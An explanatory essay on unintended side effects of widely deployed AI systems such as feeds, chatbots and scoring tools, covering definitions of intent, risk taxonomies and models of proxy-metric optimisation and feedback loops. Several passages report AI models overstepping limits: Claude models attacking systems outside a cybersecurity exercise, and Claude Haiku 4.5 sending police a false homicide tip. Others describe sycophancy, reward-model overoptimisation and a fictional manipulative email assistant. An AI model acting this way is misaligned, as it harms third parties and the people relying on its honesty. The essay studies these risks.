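# Unintended side effects of widely deployed AI systems as a category of risk

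## Which AI systems are in everyday use and what they are built to do

Unintended side effects of widely deployed AI systems are harms that AI products cause in ordinary use without anyone intending them. Recommender systems choose which videos and posts people see on YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions, draft text and keep people company. Scoring tools rank job applicants, borrowers, patients and benefit claimants for the institutions that make decisions about them.

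The everyday sense of "side effect" comes from medicine. Diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, relieves hay fever and also makes people drowsy. People with hay fever don't take it for the drowsiness, so the drowsiness is a side effect, even though the manufacturer knows about it and warns of it on the packet. When a pharmacy sells the same drug as a sleeping aid, drowsiness is the purpose.

The side effects of AI products raise three questions: how serious they are, how far they can be reduced, and how they compare with the harm from systems built to do harm, especially weapons. Around 2019 and 2020, when feeds were the main example, writers on AI risk treated the concern as a matter of priorities. Vendrov and Nixon argued in a 2019 essay that better recommender systems were among the best causes open to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.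 Chatbots have since become another example, with ChatGPT released in November 2022.

The 2019 essay named damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation as side effects of feeds. In a note added in October 2021, its authors conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". The size of the harm therefore still has to be established, which requires some knowledge of how the products work.

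### Recommender systems and engagement metrics

Vendrov and Nixon define a recommender system as software that helps people choose among a large number of items, usually by narrowing them down to a few. Their central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter (now X) and Instagram. They consider search engines and shopping sites less central because users type in a request, whereas people who open a feed ask for nothing in particular. Feeds often have settings for stating preferences, but according to Vendrov and Nixon, managing them takes so much effort that almost nobody does, so the software works mainly from users' behaviour.

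What goes in is a record of what the user has watched, clicked, liked and skipped, the same record for millions of other people, and facts about each item, such as its topic and age. What comes out is an ordered list. On a large platform the work typically runs in stages. A fast, crude filter reduces an enormous stock of items to some hundreds. A slower model then estimates, for each item left, how likely this user is to click on it, watch it to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each estimate p by a weight w and adds up the results:

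score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The company sets the weights, which strongly affect the ranking. Suppose a like earns 1 point and a comment 5. A cooking video that 10% of viewers would like and 1% would comment on scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A video about a celebrity quarrel that 4% would like and 6% would comment on scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so it goes to the top of the feed even though fewer than half as many viewers would like it. A final pass removes duplicates and places advertisements. The system then logs the user's reactions as training data for the model.

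Clicks, comments, minutes watched and daily active users are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product. The ranking model predicts some of them. Engineers also use them to evaluate changes to the system. They try a change on a random group of users, compare that group's metrics with everyone else's, and tend to keep the change if the group's metrics are higher.

*Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers the third-quarter 2026 results of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Chief financial officer Susan Li said that changes to ranking had raised the time people spend on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, by over 4%. She credited this partly to a model that ranks a whole sequence of Reels at once, where the previous one evaluated each Reel separately, and partly to richer signals about watch time. Time spent per Instagram user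 reached a record in the same quarter.

Viewers may not have found the extra minutes worthwhile. Vendrov and Nixon claimed that engagement metrics are easy to measure and improve but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They did not measure the correlation, and it may be stronger than they claimed, since people who get nothing from a feed can stop opening it. Some platforms also ask samples of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and add that prediction to the score used to rank posts. This brings the ranking closer to users' own judgement, although survey answers are far scarcer than clicks.

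### Chatbots and training on human ratings

Today's chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The input is usually much longer than the user's question because it also includes the conversation so far and instructions from the company that the user does not see, often along with search results, uploaded files and notes from earlier conversations.

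Many chatbots now carry out tasks as well. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described people using the company's Gemini app for "complex, multi-step agentic queries" (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in August 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

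Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The model can then continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant and may well respond to a question with a list of more questions. Developers therefore write or collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them.

Training on human ratings comes after that. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person, often a contractor with written guidelines, marks the better one. Once they have many thousands of such comparisons, developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number, r. They adjust this network until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible under the formula

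P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal numbers, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. An answer with a one-point lead gets a 73% chance, and one with a three-point lead gets 95%.

The reward model can now stand in for the raters, who could never read enough answers themselves. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of

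r − β · D

where D measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved and β sets how much that counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Without it, training tends to turn up answers that score very well and that people find strange or useless.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, and some have another AI model do much of the rating from a list of written principles. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can often replace the rater. Chatbot companies also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from users, which can serve as ratings too. But wherever human ratings are used, training optimises for the answer a person is predicted to pick on reading it. It does not take into account how the advice worked out a month later unless someone collects that information.

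Engagement also matters to chatbot companies, since they announce their numbers of active users much as social media companies do. These announcements alone do not show that any company trains its model to increase that number.

### Scoring tools

Employers, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use scoring tools that turn a person's record into a number, rank or warning. Staff then act on this output, though in some automated processes the decision follows directly. A bank's credit model uses loan and repayment history to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. Recruitment software ranks applicants using their CVs and test answers, in some products by how closely they resemble people the employer has hired or rated highly. Hospital tools use vital signs, laboratory results and earlier admissions to warn that a patient may deteriorate or to pick out patients for extra care. Welfare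 offices score claims for the risk of fraud or error and investigate those with the highest scores.

The developer starts from past cases with known outcomes, fits a model that separates, for example, borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid, and tests it on cases that were set aside. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The tool is therefore built to predict a recorded outcome accurately, but the record may be an imperfect guide to what the institution cares about. A welfare office, for instance, has data only on the fraud its investigators found.

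Somebody also has to choose the score at which a warning appears. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and at a given threshold the tool flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest ones. Investigators receive 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the people they look into have done nothing wrong. A higher threshold would spare many of them but let more fraud through. The choice depends on how bad the office thinks each kind of mistake is, which the AUC doesn't measure.

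Institutions are the customers for scoring tools. Users of a feed or a chatbot can close the app, but an applicant whom a scoring tool has ranked low may not know that the tool exists.

### How many people use them

The largest feeds belong to Meta. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta still has widest social media reach*, put Facebook, Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp at more than 3 billion users each in July 2026. Veiga notes that Meta reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users across its apps for the third quarter of that year, 3% more than a year earlier. That is more than 40% of the world's population. The count includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly to message each other, so the daily audience of Meta's feeds is smaller by an unknown amount.

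OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot. On 3 December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report in which OpenAI claimed more than 1.2 billion weekly users for it, up from 900 million in February. Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo. People also ask chatbots things they used to look up elsewhere. OpenAI says ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that the company has not explained how it compared the two.

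These figures are hard to compare because each company counts users in its own way, and weekly counts leave out some occasional users whom monthly counts include. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports more comparable estimates from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that applies one method to every app. Sensor Tower estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million, and Anthropic's Claude about 245 million. Google's own figure for Gemini at the time was 900 million. The counts cannot be added to get a total number of users, because many people use several products.

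The speed of adoption is less open to dispute. ChatGPT took about 44 months from launch to reach a billion users, compared with 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook, according to The News in Data. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, took 20 months by the company's own count. It had the advantage of being built into WhatsApp and Instagram, where billions of people came across it without looking for a chatbot. Meta has not published a user total for it since May 2025.

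Use is also concentrated in two assistants. In June 2026, ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts that Americans typed into seven leading assistants and Gemini received 30%, according to figures Rijo cites from the measurement firm Comscore, which gave no margins of error. When OpenAI or Google changes how it trains its chatbot, the change therefore reaches a large share of users at once.

Most of these people do not use the strongest models. DoNews reports that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly one in twelve, pay for it. Free Gemini accounts lost access to the Flash and Pro models on 9 October 2026 and can now use only Flash-Lite. The behaviour of the free versions probably matters more for side effects across a whole population than the behaviour of the models that lead the benchmarks.

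Scoring tools have no user count of this kind, because the people they score do not sign up. For the most part, only the institutions that run the software know how many applications, claims and patient records it processes.

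## What makes a harm an unintended side effect

A harm is a side effect if the people who caused it were trying to achieve something else, even if they knew it might happen. For example, drowsiness is a side effect of diphenhydramine taken for allergies, even though the drug's makers warn about it.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

Suppose a video app starts the next clip automatically, and teenagers who use it sleep an hour less on school nights. The people who built the feature may have intended this, foreseen it, overlooked it, or had no way of knowing.

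People intend both their goals and the means they choose to reach them. If a video company's autoplay feature keeps users up late, and the company also sells caffeine tablets and wants tired customers, it intends the lost sleep. More plausibly, the designers had read research on late-night screen use and expected users to sleep less, but accepted this harm because autoplay would increase viewing. Or perhaps nobody on the team considered sleep, although a small trial would have revealed the problem, which makes the harm foreseeable but not foreseen. A harm is unforeseeable if no reasonable amount of checking would have revealed it, for example because it depends on a change in school hours two years later.

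A harm is intended when the company causing it would lose something if the harm disappeared and everything else stayed the same. For example, a company that keeps people up watching videos so that it can sell them caffeine tablets would lose sales if they were well rested. An ordinary video company would lose nothing if its users were well rested and still watched for just as many hours, so their lost sleep is a side effect, whether or not the company foresaw it.

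The test is harder to apply when the harm is close to the goal. Suppose a company wants more viewing after midnight, when teenagers would otherwise be asleep. It may not be able to want that viewing without also wanting them to stay awake. If it would be just as glad of extra viewing in the afternoon, the lost sleep still counts as a side effect, though only narrowly.

Whether a harm that people foresee and accept counts as an unintended side effect is disputed, partly because the law often treats such harm as intended. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, lists five legal grades: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (something the person could not have been expected to know). The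 textbook example of oblique intent is a man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He knows the passengers are virtually certain to die, so an English jury may find that he intended to kill them, even though their deaths do not help him collect the money.

Recklessness is hard to distinguish from oblique intent when a product has very many users. Suppose a chatbot does serious harm to one user in 100,000. The risk to any given user is remote, but with a billion users the expected number of victims is 10,000. A company that knows the rate can be practically certain that there will be thousands of victims, though it can't say who they will be.

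The idea of unintended side effects draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's work on the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action. In a 1936 paper, he asked why people so often fail to see what their actions will bring about. Parvin and Pollock (2020) single out three of his reasons in *Unintended by Design*. The first is ignorance, which includes not knowing what kind of knowledge the situation calls for. The second is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. A developer who tests a chatbot on adults and then offers it to children makes this mistake. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others. Ignorance can make a harm unforeseeable, but in the other two cases someone less hurried or less committed could usually have foreseen it.

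Later writers treated "unintended" as a synonym for "unanticipated" and used it instead. As Parvin and Pollock point out, this hides the harms that people anticipated and let happen, because readers tend to assume that "unintended" means nobody foresaw the harm.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms mostly into misuse and accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought this left out a great deal. They define misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly where someone acts from malice, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a person who might be restrained or an engineer who might have been more careful. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes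 everyone's surroundings and incentives.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise only part of their forces. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis of largely defensive moves into a general war. The trains ran as intended, nobody misused them, and replacing one minister or engineer might not have changed much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

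Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a malfunction. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and early commentary blamed its vision system. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

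Side effects cut across these classes because the term is defined by people's aims rather than by how the harm came about. Misuse is excluded because the harm is intended, as when a fraudster clones a voice to trick a pensioner. But the same fraud can have a side effect if people stop trusting phone calls from their own relatives. Accidents in a deployed product overlap with side effects, since nobody intended the malfunction or the damage. Structural harms overlap too. If newspapers rewrite their headlines to suit a feed's ranking formula and the news gets worse, the feed has changed the incentives of people who may never open it, and the company that runs it did not set out to do so. The main reason for having a separate term is to cover cases such as an app that works as designed and keeps a teenager awake, which involves no misuse, no malfunction and hardly any structural change.

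The boundaries of "structural" are loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* presents structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, instead treats it as a class of risks and divides it into structural causes, causes within the AI systems themselves, and harmful feedback loops between the two.

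The post's author had suggested that the Uber crash could also be described as an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe and had put looking good first. The author largely agreed, and said that harm often comes from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objects to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, but the argument applies equally to smaller harms. He argues that "misuse" suggests someone intended the harm, while "accident" suggests no one could have predicted it, which excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases did. Krueger thinks neither term fits the most likely scenario,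 in which ordinary, somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended using "accident" for any catastrophe that the people who switched the system on did not want. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

Most of the replies under the post concerned what the word "accident" implies. Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. President Carter set up a commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island", the nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, and its report assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and still blame on Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or firm was in the wrong. Krueger called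 this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, even though competition will keep pushing them to be less careful. On the other side, one commenter noted that road safety specialists have been giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that no one was at fault.

Krueger later explained that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed that they are not. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which both sides' AI systems do what their generals ask and humanity dies in the crossfire. The remaining dispute is about how much "accident" implies about foresight, and English speakers evidently differ on that. Rob Bensinger had wanted to separate outcomes that developers intended from those they did not, and Krueger asked whether "intend" means that they sought the outcome or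 only that they could predict it. The idea of a side effect depends on the narrower meaning, that they sought it. In that sense, a known side effect is unintended even though it is not an accident as Krueger uses the word.

### The technical sense of the term

Researchers who train AI agents use "side effect" more narrowly, for a change that an agent makes to its surroundings in the course of a task and that the task did not require. Their stock example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because the shortest path runs through it. If the robot's reward counts only dirt removed, the vase has no value to it. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the robot maximises

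r − λ · d(s, s₀)

where s is the state of the room after the robot has acted, s₀ is the state it would have been in had the robot done nothing, d measures the distance between the two, and λ sets how heavily changes count. If λ is too small the vase breaks. If it is too large the robot's best move is to stay in its corner, because removing dirt also changes the room.

The penalty would be hard to apply to a feed or a chatbot. These products are meant to change what people watch, know or decide, so penalising all change would penalise the good effects along with the bad. The harm also tends to come from output that the user asked for or chose to look at, whereas the robot's damage was incidental to its task.

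Both senses can apply when companies give agents access to real computers. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models attacked systems outside their assigned exercise. Anthropic reported that the models pursued no goals beyond the exercises, and in some cases tried to stop the task, but it still judged their actions misaligned. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. As in the vase problem, the harm was a by-product of pursuing the assigned task, in this case harm to other people's servers. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

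### How three classifications treat intent

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) contains the most systematic attempt to sort harms by what the makers had in mind. It uses a decision tree, a method borrowed from safety engineers, who trace a failure back through a series of questions so as not to miss a cause. The tree starts from a large harm to society caused by AI, and its branches depend on who created the technology, what they expected and what they wanted. Harm to individuals also qualifies if it is widespread enough.

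| Question | Answer that settles the type | Type | Is the harm a side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Yes, unless users intend it |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | Yes, unless users intend it |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | Yes, unless users intend it |
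| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference | Yes, unless users intend it |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation | No |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Yes | 6. State weaponisation | No, except for harm to people nobody was targeting |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of diffused responsibility. Trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes. A harm that is bigger than expected might come from an open-source product that is unexpectedly addictive. For harm that is worse than expected, Critch and Russell suggest a popular product that creates a problem and then partly solves it, but only for its own users. They use the term "side effect" when describing willful indifference, in which creators allow widespread mental illness, misinformation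 or pollution "as a side effect of a primary goal like profit or influence". They illustrate the types with short fictional stories.

The opening questions are easy to answer for a large social media feed, since one company builds it and expects to reach billions of people. If the feed damages users' mental health, the harm counts as "worse than expected" until the company expects it. If the company then carries on, the harm counts as "willful indifference," even though the software hasn't changed.

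The tree has no question about whether the creators should have expected the harm, so an unexpected harm falls under the same type whether the company skipped an obvious trial or ran every sensible check. It also has no question about users. If fraudsters use a chatbot whose makers intend no harm, the result falls under one of the first four types, even though it is misuse. Each of those four types can therefore include side effects, as can state weaponisation when it harms people nobody was targeting, but no type consists only of side effects.

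*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection based at MIT, gives some idea of how much attention unintended harm gets from people who write about AI risk. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. They had enough information to code 1,480 of them by cause, recording whether humans or AI systems brought the risk about, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For most of the rest, the original document did not make the intent clear.

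These figures do not give the share of side effects, because the repository classes an expected outcome of pursuing a goal as "intentional" and an unexpected one as "unintentional". A data centre's carbon emissions would count as intentional if its owners expect them, although no owner wants them. The intentional risks may therefore include side effects that somebody foresaw, and the total share of side effects could be well above 35%. The percentages also count entries in documents, and Slattery and colleagues did not assess how likely or serious each risk is. They acknowledge that having a second person code every entry would have reduced the chance of error.

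Governments have mostly seen a simpler scheme. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The law firm blog Inside Privacy describes systemic risks as broad harms to society that result from widespread deployment, which is close to the idea of side effects of widely deployed systems. The examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including doctors who lose skills after working with AI and users who grow dependent on companion apps. Malfunctions also include some side effects, such as misleading medical advice.

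The fit is looser than the definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose systems, which excludes ranking algorithms and most scoring tools. They also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had included. Many of these harms are side effects. The 2026 edition leaves them to other bodies, including a United Nations panel, and their omission is not a judgment about how serious they are.

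### Hard cases

If a company keeps a profitable feature after its own staff warn that it harms people, the harm is still a side effect as long as the company would be content to have the profit without it. The warning changes what the company knows, and therefore its responsibility, though it may be unclear what the company knew if a researcher wrote a memo that no senior manager opened. The case is different when the profit depends on the harm, as when a feature keeps people in an app only by making them anxious about what they will miss when they leave. If the designers understood this and built the feature for that reason, they intended the anxiety as a means, and it is not a side effect.

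**When automation works as planned, the harm from job losses can be partly intended and partly a side effect.** Zwetsloot and Dafoe count labour displacement among structural effects, and Bengio and colleagues class it as a systemic risk. Under the test of aims, an employer who buys software to cut the payroll intends the redundancies, because they produce the savings. The employer does not intend the months without work, the missed mortgage payments or the empty shops in a town that depended on the call centre. These are side effects, though easy to foresee. If the employer bought the software to serve more customers with the same staff, and a slower competitor had to lay people off, those redundancies are side effects too.

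**An AI agent files a false police tip during a test.** On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a message claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page did not describe a suspect. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited buying things, signing in to sites or registering on them, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid the model to fill in and send forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic told the police on 7 October,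 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and the department called the delay unacceptable.

Nobody wanted the tip, and the model was not behaving as Anthropic intended, so this was an accident. It was also a side effect in the technical sense, because the model disturbed its surroundings while doing a task. Anthropic probably could have foreseen it, since whoever wrote the list of prohibitions was already thinking about what an agent might do on a live website, and many websites have forms. But the harm came from a test, so it is not a side effect of a widely deployed system, though it would be if a customer's agent did the same thing during an ordinary task.

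When a military AI system picks out the wrong building, the deaths that follow can be an unintended side effect, but they belong with the harms of military AI. *Unintended Consequences*, an encyclopedia entry, defines collateral damage as injury to people and property other than the intended targets, and gives the destruction of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign as an example. If the attackers meant to hit something else, the deaths in the embassy were a side effect of the attack. No AI was at fault there, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI system's error. The deaths of neighbours are also a side effect when a bomb hits the right building and the planners expected some of them to die. These cases differ from harms caused by a feed or a chatbot because a weapon is built to destroy things and an error changes who suffers, whereas a video app that did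 its job perfectly need not hurt anyone.

Economists' concept of an externality is related, but it would sort some of these cases differently. In the textbook definition quoted in *Unintended Consequences*, an externality is an effect on other producers or consumers that the market price doesn't reflect. Unemployment in the call centre town fits this definition, at least in part. A teenager's lost sleep fits less well, because the teenager is the app's own customer. Policies that make companies pay for harm to outsiders would therefore miss much of the harm a product does to its users.

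### Whether "unintended" is an excuse

Parvin and Pollock make their case against the word "unintended" through a conversation in a coffee shop. An enthusiast for "smart cities" describes a control centre that will clear traffic for ambulances. A feminist scholar raises mass surveillance, the risk of hackers disabling a centralised system, the environmental cost of all the sensors, and the long wait that patients will still face at the hospital. The enthusiast shrugs and says that there are always unintended consequences. This ends the discussion, even though the scholar has just predicted each of these problems.

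According to Parvin and Pollock, people in technology increasingly call effects "unintended" when they can anticipate them but the effects lie outside their own specialism. An engineer can admit that a problem exists, claim to share the critic's values, and leave it to an ethics board or a legislature, usually after the product is in use. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick". The angel claims authority over one small sphere and pleads powerlessness everywhere else, which looks like modesty. Someone who tunes a feed for watch time and treats its effect on users' sleep as the policy team's responsibility would be doing the same.

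The charge is persuasive against companies that stay ignorant because nobody required them to check. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, observes that designers could assess a technology's likely impact while developing it, but not all of them do, and legislators often want evidence of harm before they act. A developer who never checks can then truthfully say that the harm was unforeseen. How much was foreseeable depends on which checks we can reasonably expect, and a company with a billion users can afford more of them than a start-up can.

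The coffee shop scene is weak evidence of how people actually talk. Parvin and Pollock describe it as a composite of their own encounters, and they do not count how often the phrase ends a discussion and how often it opens one. They also grant that the phrase is useful to critics, who can expose a problem without first proving that somebody is to blame. That matters for AI products because outsiders can often measure a harm but seldom have the internal documents that would show what a company knew.

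A defender of the word can add that people may still be to blame for unintended harm. The law can hold people responsible for harm they did not want if they were negligent or reckless, and the replies to Krueger make the same point about accidents. Describing every foreseen harm as intended would not help either, because a company that tolerates harm for profit may well stop if a fine makes the harmful feature unprofitable, while someone who wants the harm for its own sake has to be prevented in some other way. Whether intention also makes a harm morally worse is a separate question.

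The defence works for the concept but only partly for how people use it. If listeners take "unintended" to mean "unforeseen", a company that calls a harm unintended benefits from the confusion even when it hasn't lied. The remedy that follows from Parvin and Pollock's distinction is to also ask who expected the harm, and when, whenever someone calls it unintended.

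## How side effects arise and spread

A company can foresee a side effect only if someone understands how its product might cause it. Writers on AI harms describe at least six mechanisms, and one product can set off several of them. The most general starts when developers of feeds, chatbots and scoring tools pick a number that stands in for what people want and build the product to increase it.

### Optimising a proxy metric

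Suppose a feed ranks videos by a score M, such as the minutes a user will probably watch. Some of those minutes come from the video's value to the user, V, because it is funny or useful. Others come from a pull, E, that has nothing to do with value, such as a promised revelation that never arrives. Then

M = V + E

Measure V and E as differences from the average video, so that both average zero, and assume that they are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The pull may also cost the user something, such as sleep. If each unit of pull costs c units of value, the user's welfare is

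W = V − cE

The ranking depends only on M. When two independent normal quantities add up to m, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance, a measure of how much it differs from video to video. Writing E[ ] with brackets for an average,

E[V | M = m] = m · var V / (var V + var E)

E[E | M = m] = m · var E / (var V + var E)

Subtracting c times the average pull from the average value gives

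E[W | M = m] = m (var V − c · var E) / (var V + var E)

If value and pull have equal variances and c = 1.2, a video that scores 3 gets, on average, 1.5 points from value and 1.5 from pull. The pull lowers the user's welfare by 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, so the net effect is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, which is worse than a random video would give on average.

Stronger selection increases the harm. Each extra point of score adds half a point of value and half a point of pull, and that pull harms the user by 0.6, so a video that scores 6 leaves the user at −0.6. If V and E each have a variance of 1, about one video in 60 scores 3 or more, and one in 90,000 scores 6 or more. A platform with more videos and a more accurate model can fill the feed with higher-scoring videos, and so do more harm.

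An engineer who compared the metric with users' own judgement could easily miss this, because M and V have a correlation of 0.71 in the example, which would make watch time look like a good measure of value. The harm arises only if c is larger than var V / var E. If c were 0.5, the same video would leave the user 0.75 better off, and if the pull did no harm at all, the flawed metric would just do less good than a perfect one. The weak correlation that Vendrov and Nixon complain of, between engagement and what users care about, therefore doesn't establish harm unless someone also measures how much the pull hurts users. Since zero stands for the average video, a user at −0.3 may still be better off than without the app.

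Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure which used to track a goal can stop tracking it once people optimise for it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment on language models by Gao and colleagues (2023). They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the imitations. At first, scores from the large model and the imitations both rose. With more optimisation, the large model's scores fell while the imitations' scores kept rising.

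That reversal requires a harm that grows faster than the pull. In the formula above, selection either always helps or always hurts. But if W = V − 0.5E² and both variances are 1, average welfare is m/2 − 0.25 − m²/8, which rises until m = 2 and then falls. A developer who tried mild optimisation and saw users benefit could wrongly conclude that more optimisation would be better.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that raters who lack expertise in a subject judge chatbot answers by their fluency, confidence and length. Raters also tend to prefer agreement to correction, which can make a chatbot sycophantic.

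An AI system can learn harmful behaviour that nobody designed. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains to the user why each one is a good idea. The assistant learns from which suggestions people send, and they send more when the explanation makes them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might take offence. Over several years it teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and to fear offending each other. Its makers later regret not having also asked users how they felt about their email.

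### Predictions that change what they predict

Scoring tools often alter what they predict because people act on the scores, whereas ranking a video, as in the video example, doesn't alter its value. Großmann uses the term "performative prediction", from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, for predictions that influence their own outcomes.

In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a free tool predicts things about people from public data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start to steal. Police use the same tool to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and reports of the arrests become new data. The tool would do well on the usual tests throughout, since the people it rates as risky do get arrested more often. An accuracy measure such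 as the AUC doesn't show whether the tool only predicted the arrests or also helped cause them.

A feedback loop can also run through the records alone, without anyone's behaviour getting worse. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of drug offences, but past policing has left 60 on record in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide their patrols 60 to 40, they will find offences in about the same ratio, so the new data will seem to confirm the old and the error will persist. If they send every patrol to the district with the longer record, the next hundred recorded offences will all come from there, and the totals will become 160 and 40.

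In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive policing algorithm on drug offences recorded by the police in Oakland, California, and compared its targets with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to neighbourhoods where they had made many arrests, and would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of offences found in targeted places by 20%, the algorithm's predictions for those places rose further.

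The records and the algorithm were real, but the loop was simulated, so the result shows only what would have happened if officers had followed the predictions. Drug offences are also more prone to such a loop than burglaries, because police mostly learn of them by looking. Victims report burglaries wherever the patrols are, so new reports should do more to correct errors in burglary data. Lending has a related problem, because a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, and so can't tell from its records that the refusal was a mistake.

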